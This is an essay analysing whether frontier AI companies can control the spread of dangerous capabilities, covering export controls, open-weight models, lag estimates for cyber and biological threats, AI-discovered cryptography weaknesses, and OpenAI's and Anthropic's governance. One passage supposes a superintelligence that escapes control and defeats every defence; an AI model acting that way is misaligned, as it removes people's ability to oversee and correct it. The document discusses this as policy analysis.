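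The chairmen want Washington to support American open models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to choose striking cases. But they explain convincingly why American companies use Chinese models, which are cheap, adaptable and close enough to the frontier in performance. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth. In Smalley's (2026) report on the findings, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, went further and argued that China has pursued worldwide dependence on its open models because it is weaker at the frontier.

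### What slows the spread

Access to chips limits the spread of frontier capabilities more than anything else, because data centres are much harder to move across borders than ideas. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it announced that it would tighten the limits. These controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, experiment with new methods and serve many customers at once. Distillation weakens the controls by giving developers some of the results of American computing, but they still need chips.

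Export controls limit the training of AI models better than they limit what happens afterward. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that the controls restrict the chips used to train frontier models but do little about the data China gathers by using AI across its factories. Open models take less computing power to deploy, so progress from this data depends less and less on the newest chips. The controls also have no effect on a Chinese model that Airbnb runs on American servers.

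Running a model at scale is expensive wherever the chips are. Even at half a byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, the combined memory of nearly fifty 32-gigabyte gaming cards. Serving millions of people takes far more. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. A small group can download a near-frontier model and rent enough machines to use it, but can't match what a frontier company does with thousands of copies at once.

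Secrecy slows the spread of capabilities through channels that depend on the leader's knowledge. Keeping a model unreleased slows it further, because competitors can't distil the model without access to it and may not know what it can do. The leader then gives up sales, as Anthropic did for several months with its Mythos models, and has to guard the weights. Withholding the model also doesn't slow a rival that reaches the same capability independently.

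The supply of open weights could shrink too. The House chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would slow the spread of future models, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep it.

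## Does the spread of the technology make control an illusion?

A careful company that builds a dangerous capability first will usually see other people using it within months. Some critics conclude that the company never had the control it promised. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capabilities spread from the leading company to everyone else after a lag.
2. The lag is too short for people to protect themselves.
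3. Nobody can lengthen it enough.
4. A company can protect people from a capability only while nobody else has it.

If all four are true, the leading company's control is an illusion. Hardly anyone defends the whole argument, and the writers who come closest want very different things.

### What the critics recommend

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a capability from spreading. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They point out that many organisations already know how to train capable models and that any government can afford to. As training gets cheaper, a state would have to watch more and more people to prevent it. They think restriction also creates dangers. If thousands of applications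 depend on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread from computer to computer in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience, preparing society to withstand harm. Some of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI turns out. They admit that others, such as encouraging competition through open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend these too, because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. A reader who takes that risk more seriously can accept their case for preparation but reject their case for open models.

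In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner accepts that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects a proposal to keep models that dangerous from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the models. She thinks this would fail, and that trying it would take away a good deal of freedom. Dangerous capabilities appear at the frontier some time before they spread, and she wants people to use that time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences.

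Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, goes much further. In *The future of AI is already written*, published on its website, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less fixed the course of civilisation. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, they write, a ban can delay it but not prevent it. They think full automation is such a technology and would bring huge benefits, so they want to speed it up.

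Supporters of open models have at least two separate arguments. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was long Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the greater danger is a few companies controlling the systems through which everyone gets information. This concern about power would apply even if capabilities spread slowly. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, argues that openness would slow the race. He proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, while allowing them to keep internal and research models private.

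These views have different consequences for a careful company at the frontier. For Toner, such a company is useful because its lead gives everyone else time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not depend on it. If Mechanize is right, it hardly matters who leads. Under Gold's law, the company would lose its lead on the day it began selling a model.

### Any one capability spreads, but the frontier moves

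Toner distinguishes the best model at a given moment from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper to copy every year. She asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land.

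A company could therefore stay ahead forever and still eventually lose control of every capability it introduced. This is a problem for a company that hopes to keep terrorists from getting a weapon. It matters less to one that wants to reach superintelligence first, because it only has to be ahead at the critical time. Toner similarly does not apply her argument to the risk that AI takes over, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

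Some people reply that whoever has the frontier model can use it to defend against weaker ones, for example by using a new model to develop a vaccine against a virus designed with an old one. Toner thinks this could work to some extent in some cases. Somebody would still have to manufacture the vaccine and persuade people to take it.

### Two cases with a six-month lag

Whether a lag is too short depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose everyone else gets a capability six months after the leader, roughly the lag testers have measured for open-weight models.

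In the first case, the leader's model can find a serious flaw in a widely used program. The leader tells the program's makers, who write a patch, and users install it within three months. By the time attackers get a model that can find the flaw, the last machine has been patched for three months. The lag was long enough for the leader's model to do a great deal of good.

In the second case, the leader's model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and society needs three years to prepare vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on laboratory suppliers. The capability spreads after six months, so people are exposed for the remaining 30 months. If there is a 1% chance of a major attack in each of those months, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

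A longer lag or an earlier start would reduce this figure. If people saw the danger coming a year before the leader's model had the capability, they could begin preparing then.

| Lag | Advance warning | Months exposed | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 30 | 26% |
| 12 months | None | 24 | 21% |
| 6 months | 1 year | 18 | 17% |
| 12 months | 1 year | 12 | 11% |

None of these lags is long enough to make people safe, but the risk in the last row is less than half that in the first. A few extra months can therefore be well worth having, so the claim that the lag is "too short to secure anyone" is too strong even for the harder case.

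Real threats are messier than these two. Some hospitals and water plants run old machines that nobody updates, so part of the software problem lasts for years. And some biological defences are quick, since a government can stockpile masks or require companies to screen DNA orders much faster than it can develop a vaccine. The worst situation is probably several threats arriving together. Toner says she doesn't much like humanity's chances if it has to deal with several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and possible loss of control within a few years.

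Advance warning is a weaker argument for the strategy if others could have given the same warning without the company. Suppose the virus-making capability would have spread at month 12 without the careful company. If nobody had seen it coming, people would have started their three years of preparation then and been exposed for all 36 months. The company's discovery at month 0 cuts the exposure to 30 months, even though it brings the spread forward to month 6. But if forecasters could have given the same warning at month 0 by studying weaker models, people would have been exposed for only 24 months without the company, so its entry adds six months.

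Forecasters can give some warning of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later reached 93%. But a programming score doesn't show which attacks to prepare for. The warning in biology was more specific. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the time to prepare had already begun.

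People have often failed to use the time they had to prepare. In August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter on hacking. The letter warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). It also said that decisive use of "the defenders' window" could make the digital world much more secure, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments neglect resilience partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large. If they are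 right, a longer lag would help less than the table suggests, because governments might waste the extra months too.

### Can anyone lengthen the lag?

*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy and easy to repurpose. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) claims only that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. This claim is easier to defend because it allows that restrictions may work while there are few developers.

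Amodei replies that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI will probably fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If so, chip controls can succeed without being permanent.

But Amodei and the *Bulletin* are talking about different things. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models. Controls may therefore help keep America ahead of China but do little to stop a terrorist who uses last year's model. In an interview with Wiblin, Toner complained that there had been very little clarity or agreement about what the controls were for. That makes it hard to say whether they are working. The International Center for Law & Economics'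 *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects the main question to shift from whether adversaries can get computing power to whether defenders can harden the systems that people use.

A leading company can also lengthen the lag by keeping its strongest models closed, though it can't decide this for other companies. Gold's law would cut the lag after release to zero, because a company would have to publish a model's weights on the day it went on sale. In the software case, people would then be exposed for three months unless the software's makers had fixed the flaw beforehand. The company could still keep the model internal until they had fixed it. The law might encourage companies to wait longer before release, because they could never take a published model back.

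Gold may also be right that the law would slow investment, since a company that had to give away its product would find it harder to pay for the next one. But the law would not bind developers abroad, and companies could avoid it by using their best models only for their own research. The public would then know less about the most advanced models, and the race to build them could continue out of public view.

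### Does protection require a monopoly?

The premise that a company can protect people only while it alone has a capability is the weakest of the four. A software patch works no matter how many attackers have a model that could have found the flaw, and a vaccine still protects people after the recipe for the virus is on the internet. Of the four kinds of control a leading company might want, only dominance over everyone else depends on no one else having the capability.

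The premise is much more plausible for dangers that nobody can defend against. If one reckless developer could build a superintelligence that escaped control and defeated every defence, a careful company would have to stop that developer or get it to behave differently. This is why some supporters of the strategy want a pivotal act. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest against the most ambitious version of the strategy, in which one company makes the world permanently safe, and much weaker against the version in which a company finds dangers early and helps people prepare.

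### The cryptography findings

The argument was tested at the end of 2026. Much of the encryption on the internet begins with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. This is safe because it relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but, as far as anyone knew, impractical to solve. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the government's standards for post-quantum encryption, which rest on different mathematics.

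VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that at least three companies had reported unexpectedly fast progress, though the third, Google, had done so "to a lesser extent". The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The discussions had gone on in secret since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

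The findings support the claim that capabilities spread. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so neither could have kept such knowledge secret by staying silent. They acknowledged in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

The lag may be long enough for some defenders but far too short for others. If followers are six months behind the models that existed in summer 2026, they will have similar abilities in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner, so they may finish at about the right time. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google's target is 2029 and the federal government's deadline is 2030. If followers do catch up in early 2027, the government could be exposed for more than three years.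 They may need more than six months, though, because an attack that takes a lot of computing power is harder for developers who are short of chips.

New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Delay is the only defence for that information, and it works only if the secrets stop mattering before anyone can read them. For example, a stolen credit card number may be worthless in three years, but a spy's name could still get someone killed.

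Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to lengthen the lag. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Anthropic did publish separate research on 30 November describing an attack that weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, but that attack has no practical use today.

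Warning defenders also showed attackers where to look. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, concluded from the government's advisory that a common family of codes based on 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but a hostile government can read the same advisory. The companies could hardly have avoided this, since people will not replace their encryption unless they are told something is wrong with it.

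Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. Her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls for AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate and to be careful about what they disclose, but not to slow discovery. She argues that people trust codes because they have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". *Fortune* disclosed alongside the essay that her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products.

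She is right that researchers who stop looking will not know what an adversary might find. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, which makes containment look hopeless in the long run. But a pause could still delay an adversary who depends on American work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the research, and it could not steal attacks that had not been developed. Whether the pause was wise depends on how close other researchers were to making the same discoveries on their own, which outsiders cannot tell.

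In this case, being at the frontier was useful because the companies found a danger before the public had models that could exploit it, and the government issued a warning. It is less clear that one of those companies needed to be founded for safety. OpenAI also found and reported weaknesses, so the government would probably have learned of the danger without Anthropic. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the state now exercises some of the control that the strategy's supporters hoped a careful company would have.

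### If someone will build it anyway

The strategy's first premise supports its critics' argument. People who build AI because "someone will" believe that several others are able and willing to do it. If so, those others will also be able to reproduce whatever the careful company builds.

Some invented numbers illustrate the tension between the two beliefs. Suppose that each rival has a 50% chance of building powerful AI if the careful company stays out, that the careful company has an 80% chance of persuading each rival to adopt a vital precaution, and that all these chances are independent.

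| Number of rivals | Chance that someone builds it anyway | Chance that every rival adopts the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 11% |

A company with ten rivals has a stronger excuse for building AI than a company with few, because it can be almost certain that its absence would change nothing. But it has little chance of persuading all ten to be careful. Its prospects are better where partial success helps, because nine careful rivals are better than none. Rivals also aren't independent when a law can bind all of them at once. A company that believes it has many capable rivals therefore has more reason to seek legislation and less reason to rely on setting an example.

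Amodei's essays describe the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable but also hold that people can influence how it turns out. In January 2026 he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", though he also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In September he wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but in the same essay he called for slower progress. In November he still held that developers can change the odds of disaster, while describing a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

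The case for leading AI development can be read consistently if "someone will" means only that someone will eventually build powerful AI. People can still change when it arrives, how carefully its developers build it, and how well everyone else has prepared. A single company can affect each of these a little, and governments can affect them much more. On this reading, even if the technology spreads, the company's lead gives defenders a few months of notice, and its success gives it more influence over rivals and lawmakers.

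To be consistent, the company has to give up its larger claims. It cannot promise to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for long, or justify racing to be first by saying that the winner will decide how things go.

Mechanize's determinism leaves no room for this reading, but it is hard to believe in full. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never used them for transport, and that subsidies made renewable energy competitive long before the market would have. He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable. If people forgo a technology, its supporters can always say that it didn't offer a decisive advantage, or that not enough time has passed. And he notes that Mechanize is recruiting, which would be unnecessary if its goal were certain to come about without it. (Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, also has a stake in the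 argument.)

Barnett and colleagues have good evidence that one inventor rarely matters. The weaknesses in encryption, which two companies found separately, would fit on their list. But simultaneous discovery happens among people who are already looking, so it doesn't show whether a society could decide to look later or to work on defences first. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans can delay a technology. In the biological case, a delay of 30 months would remove the whole period of exposure, so delay alone could prevent an attack.

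If determinism were true, it would defeat the strategy's opponents too. A pause, a treaty with China and Tegmark's safety standards would all work only if people can hold back a useful technology. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the spread of the technology to argue against a pause, saying that a treaty did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading and will not rein in AI. A critic who wants a pause therefore has to argue that governments acting together can control the technology even though one company can't, perhaps because they can control the supply of chips.

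The nuclear example supports that view more than the *Free Beacon* suggests. More than eighty years after the first atomic test, nine countries have nuclear weapons. A delay anywhere near that long in the spread of AI would give people time to develop almost every defence they now lack. Nuclear weapons spread slowly largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries could make and inspectors could look for. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip, but developers need fewer chips each year to reach any given level of ability.

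## Can the company keep its purpose as it grows?

A careful company has to buy the same chips as its careless rivals, and donors can't cover the cost. So it takes money from investors who want a return, signs contracts that it can honour only by growing, and pays its staff partly in shares. Critics argue that these commitments give the company's leaders reasons to hurry, and that it will no longer be the company its founders meant to build by the time it leads the field.

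The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic anticipated that growth could pull their companies away from their purpose. They gave power over each business to people with no claim on its profits, wrote a public purpose into its charter, and published promises about when they would hold back AI development.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no owners to pay. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never buy enough computing power, so they set up a company beneath the nonprofit that could take investment. They capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

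On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors, among them Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director had lost their seats.

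The directors still had their legal powers and could have refused to give way, but they would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. It is less clear that profit was put ahead of safety. At the time, the directors gave no example of a danger that Altman had ignored, and a law firm that reviewed the events later blamed a breakdown of trust rather than worries about safety. Some employees may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board.

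The departures that followed are better evidence about safety. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. Resignations like these change a company even if its rules stay the same, because the people who leave are often those who would have objected to later decisions.

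In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit parent give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after former employees objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware became involved. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

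| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governed the business | The foundation appoints and removes the business's directors |
| The nonprofit's share of profits | Everything above the investors' caps | About 26% of the shares, with a right to more if their value rises enough |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board | A foundation committee can stop a release, and directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions |

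The foundation kept its formal power over safety but gave up most of the money it would have received if AI makes its owners extremely rich, which is the case the profit caps were written for. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's independence depends heavily on who they are. These terms may not last. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make it difficult to sell shares.

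### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the advantage with the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

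Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore created a stockholder with no interest in profit, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five seats for trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries.

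Anthropic had promised that the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years, a deadline that Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, puts at September 2027. In April 2026 the company announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) both describe how the share offering then added a second centre of power.

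| Holder | Power | Claim on profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust (Class T) | Elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval | None |
| The seven founders' joint company (Class F) | Has 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| The public, staff and founders as ordinary owners (Class A) | Share the remaining 49.9% | Full |
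| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | No vote, except where the law requires one | Full |
| Employees (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | None |

This protects Anthropic well from outside investors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but can't use those shares to elect any directors. Anthropic tells buyers of ordinary shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The founders' share keeps its power even if they sell or give away nearly all their other stock, and it disappears only after the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

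The Trust's protection against the founders is weaker. Its trustees can replace directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing. The Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but one of those appointments also needs someone else's approval, and without that seat the Trust has only three.

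People have argued for years about whether anyone could overrule the Trust. Anthropic originally said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic should publish the details, since OpenAI had shown that people with power on paper may not have it in practice. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found wording in the charter at the time that seemed to protect the Trust as long as it kept its special stock.

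The 2026 filing seems to have shifted the power to overrule the Trust to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This arrangement is odd given what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote. They might use that vote to defend the mission, since many joined because of it, but they also own shares that would probably lose value if the Trust did something drastic.

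The trustees choose their own successors. The first five included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who was running Effective Ventures US, an organisation at the centre of effective altruism. The four now serving are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees are well qualified to notice a scandal, but they might find it harder to judge a warning sign in a model's training without help.

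### The share offering and the filing

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), they opened at $111.50 but closed the next day at $88.91. Zinner puts the amount Anthropic keeps at about $117 billion, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies.

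In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might make some investors pay less for its stock. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the final price was above the company's initial range of $70 to $78. Investors evidently didn't expect the mission to reduce their returns much.

Anthropic's contracts now put more pressure on it than its shareholders' votes do. By the time of its final prospectus, it had committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Together with the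 $117 billion from the offering, that covers a little over a quarter of the commitments, and customers or new investors will have to supply the rest. A long pause could leave Anthropic unable to pay for its data centres, so it has a strong reason to keep growing even if no shareholder demands it.

Some of Anthropic's creditors also own shares in it. Broadcom supplies it with equipment, offers it financing, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

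Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but doesn't rank them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in an article ABC News republished, that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts in the same article said Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, which is much harder to measure than profit.

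*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is unusual, but companies list every danger they can think of in such filings so that shareholders can't later sue over a surprise. Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are more informative, because it could be sued if they were misleading. According to Mowshowitz, the company won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, its core business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

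This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He can still be sincere, just as a factory owner can support a pollution law while polluting as much as competitors until it passes. But Anthropic has told its investors that it will keep building what he wants limited, which means the work would continue if the limits never became law.

### The promise to pause

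Anthropic's scaling policy was supposed to bind the company even if nobody else was bound, and the company weakened that promise in two steps.

| Version | What it promised about pausing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if its models' abilities outran the safeguards its policy required |
| October 2024 | The duty remained, but Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones |
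| February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promised to slow or stop alone, and would delay mainly when it believed it had a significant lead |

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It replaced the old promise with regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals, and recommendations for the whole industry. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

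The argument about rivals is serious, and critics of unilateral pauses had made it long before, but Anthropic already had plenty of rivals in 2023. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders because it applies when a rival is about to catch up and the company has a lot to lose by stopping. The new version applies mainly when the company has the least to lose. By the end of 2026 the leading companies were weeks apart, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it didn't have the significant lead that would trigger the delay.

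The company's defenders can reply that a rule nobody will follow is worse than an honest statement of intent. If Anthropic would have fallen behind by stopping, its staff would have had a strong reason to conclude that each new model was just below the threshold. Removing the rule removes that temptation. But accepting this defence also means accepting the critics' main claim, that competition was strong enough to make the company abandon its best-known safeguard.

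### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin tried to describe what Anthropic had become in a list of nine complaints. Amodei answered with sacrifices the company had made for safety over the same year. Mowshowitz reproduces the complaints and summarises the reply, which also has nine items.

| Calvin's complaint | What it shows |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team | Anthropic plans to keep growing, as any company in its position would |
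| Deals for $500 billion in compute | A long pause has become much harder to afford |
| Claude leads 26% of AI development work | Automation of AI research is well under way, though Anthropic published the figure itself |
| Heavy spending of compute on speeding up AI research | Anthropic is pursuing what it wants the law to limit |
| The new scaling policy | It dropped a promise when keeping it looked expensive |
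| A weaker framework for legal compliance | It avoided binding itself on the internal use of models, where some of the worst dangers begin |
| The letter to Congress about Claude's hacking | It gave legislators too comfortable an account, then corrected it |
| "You can't do safety from second place" | Very little without the speaker's name and the rest of the conversation |
| The draft federal bill | It was willing to trade away parts of state law |

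| Amodei's costly choice | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 and other state laws | It took a political risk, for rules close to what it already did |
| Strict biological safeguards | It annoys paying customers to protect people who pay it nothing |
| Delaying its Mythos models | It gave up months of sales and part of its lead |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Not much, since publishing an essay is cheap |
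| The clash with the Department of War | It risked a $200 million deal and a blacklisting over two limits on military use |
| Support for chip export controls | It angered powerful people, but the controls also hold back its Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | It gave up revenue, and also made distillation harder |
| Long reports on its models' risks | It hands critics their evidence |
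| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | It is very generous, but a donation doesn't restrain the company |

A choice is good evidence of purpose only if a purely profit-seeking company would have chosen differently. The biological safeguards and the Mythos delay meet this test best, and the Pentagon dispute comes close. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) recounts that the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. He adds that the dispute took Claude to the top of the app rankings as ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions, though Anthropic could hardly have counted on that. The stock gift involved the most money, about $70 billion for 846.8 million shares at the offer price.

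Mowshowitz thinks these choices came at substantial cost and that none was a "nefarious scheme", though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. That seems right. Amodei claims that the costly choices far outweigh the complaints, and he has the better argument on whether Anthropic will give up money for its principles.

Four of Calvin's strongest items concern how fast Anthropic builds and automates AI, and a fifth concerns its promise to stop. By contrast, almost everything on Amodei's list meant giving up revenue, political favour or staff time. Only the Mythos delay meant giving up part of a lead, and even that held back sales, not necessarily research. So both men can be right. Anthropic has kept a good deal of its original concern about misuse, but much less of its original reluctance to push the frontier forward.

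### The movement's money

The same question applies to effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with the AI industry, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams calls for humanists to take the lead instead.

D'Ancona reports that, at the opening price, the seven founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each and the company's 5,300 employees an average of $59 million. About 600 employees had more than $100 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their stock to good causes, and staff have pledged 50% of theirs. Together with the company's matching gifts and its public benefit fund, these pledges came to $390 billion. If that total moved in line with the share price, it was about $310 billion a day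 later, still more than seventy times what Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes by November 2025.

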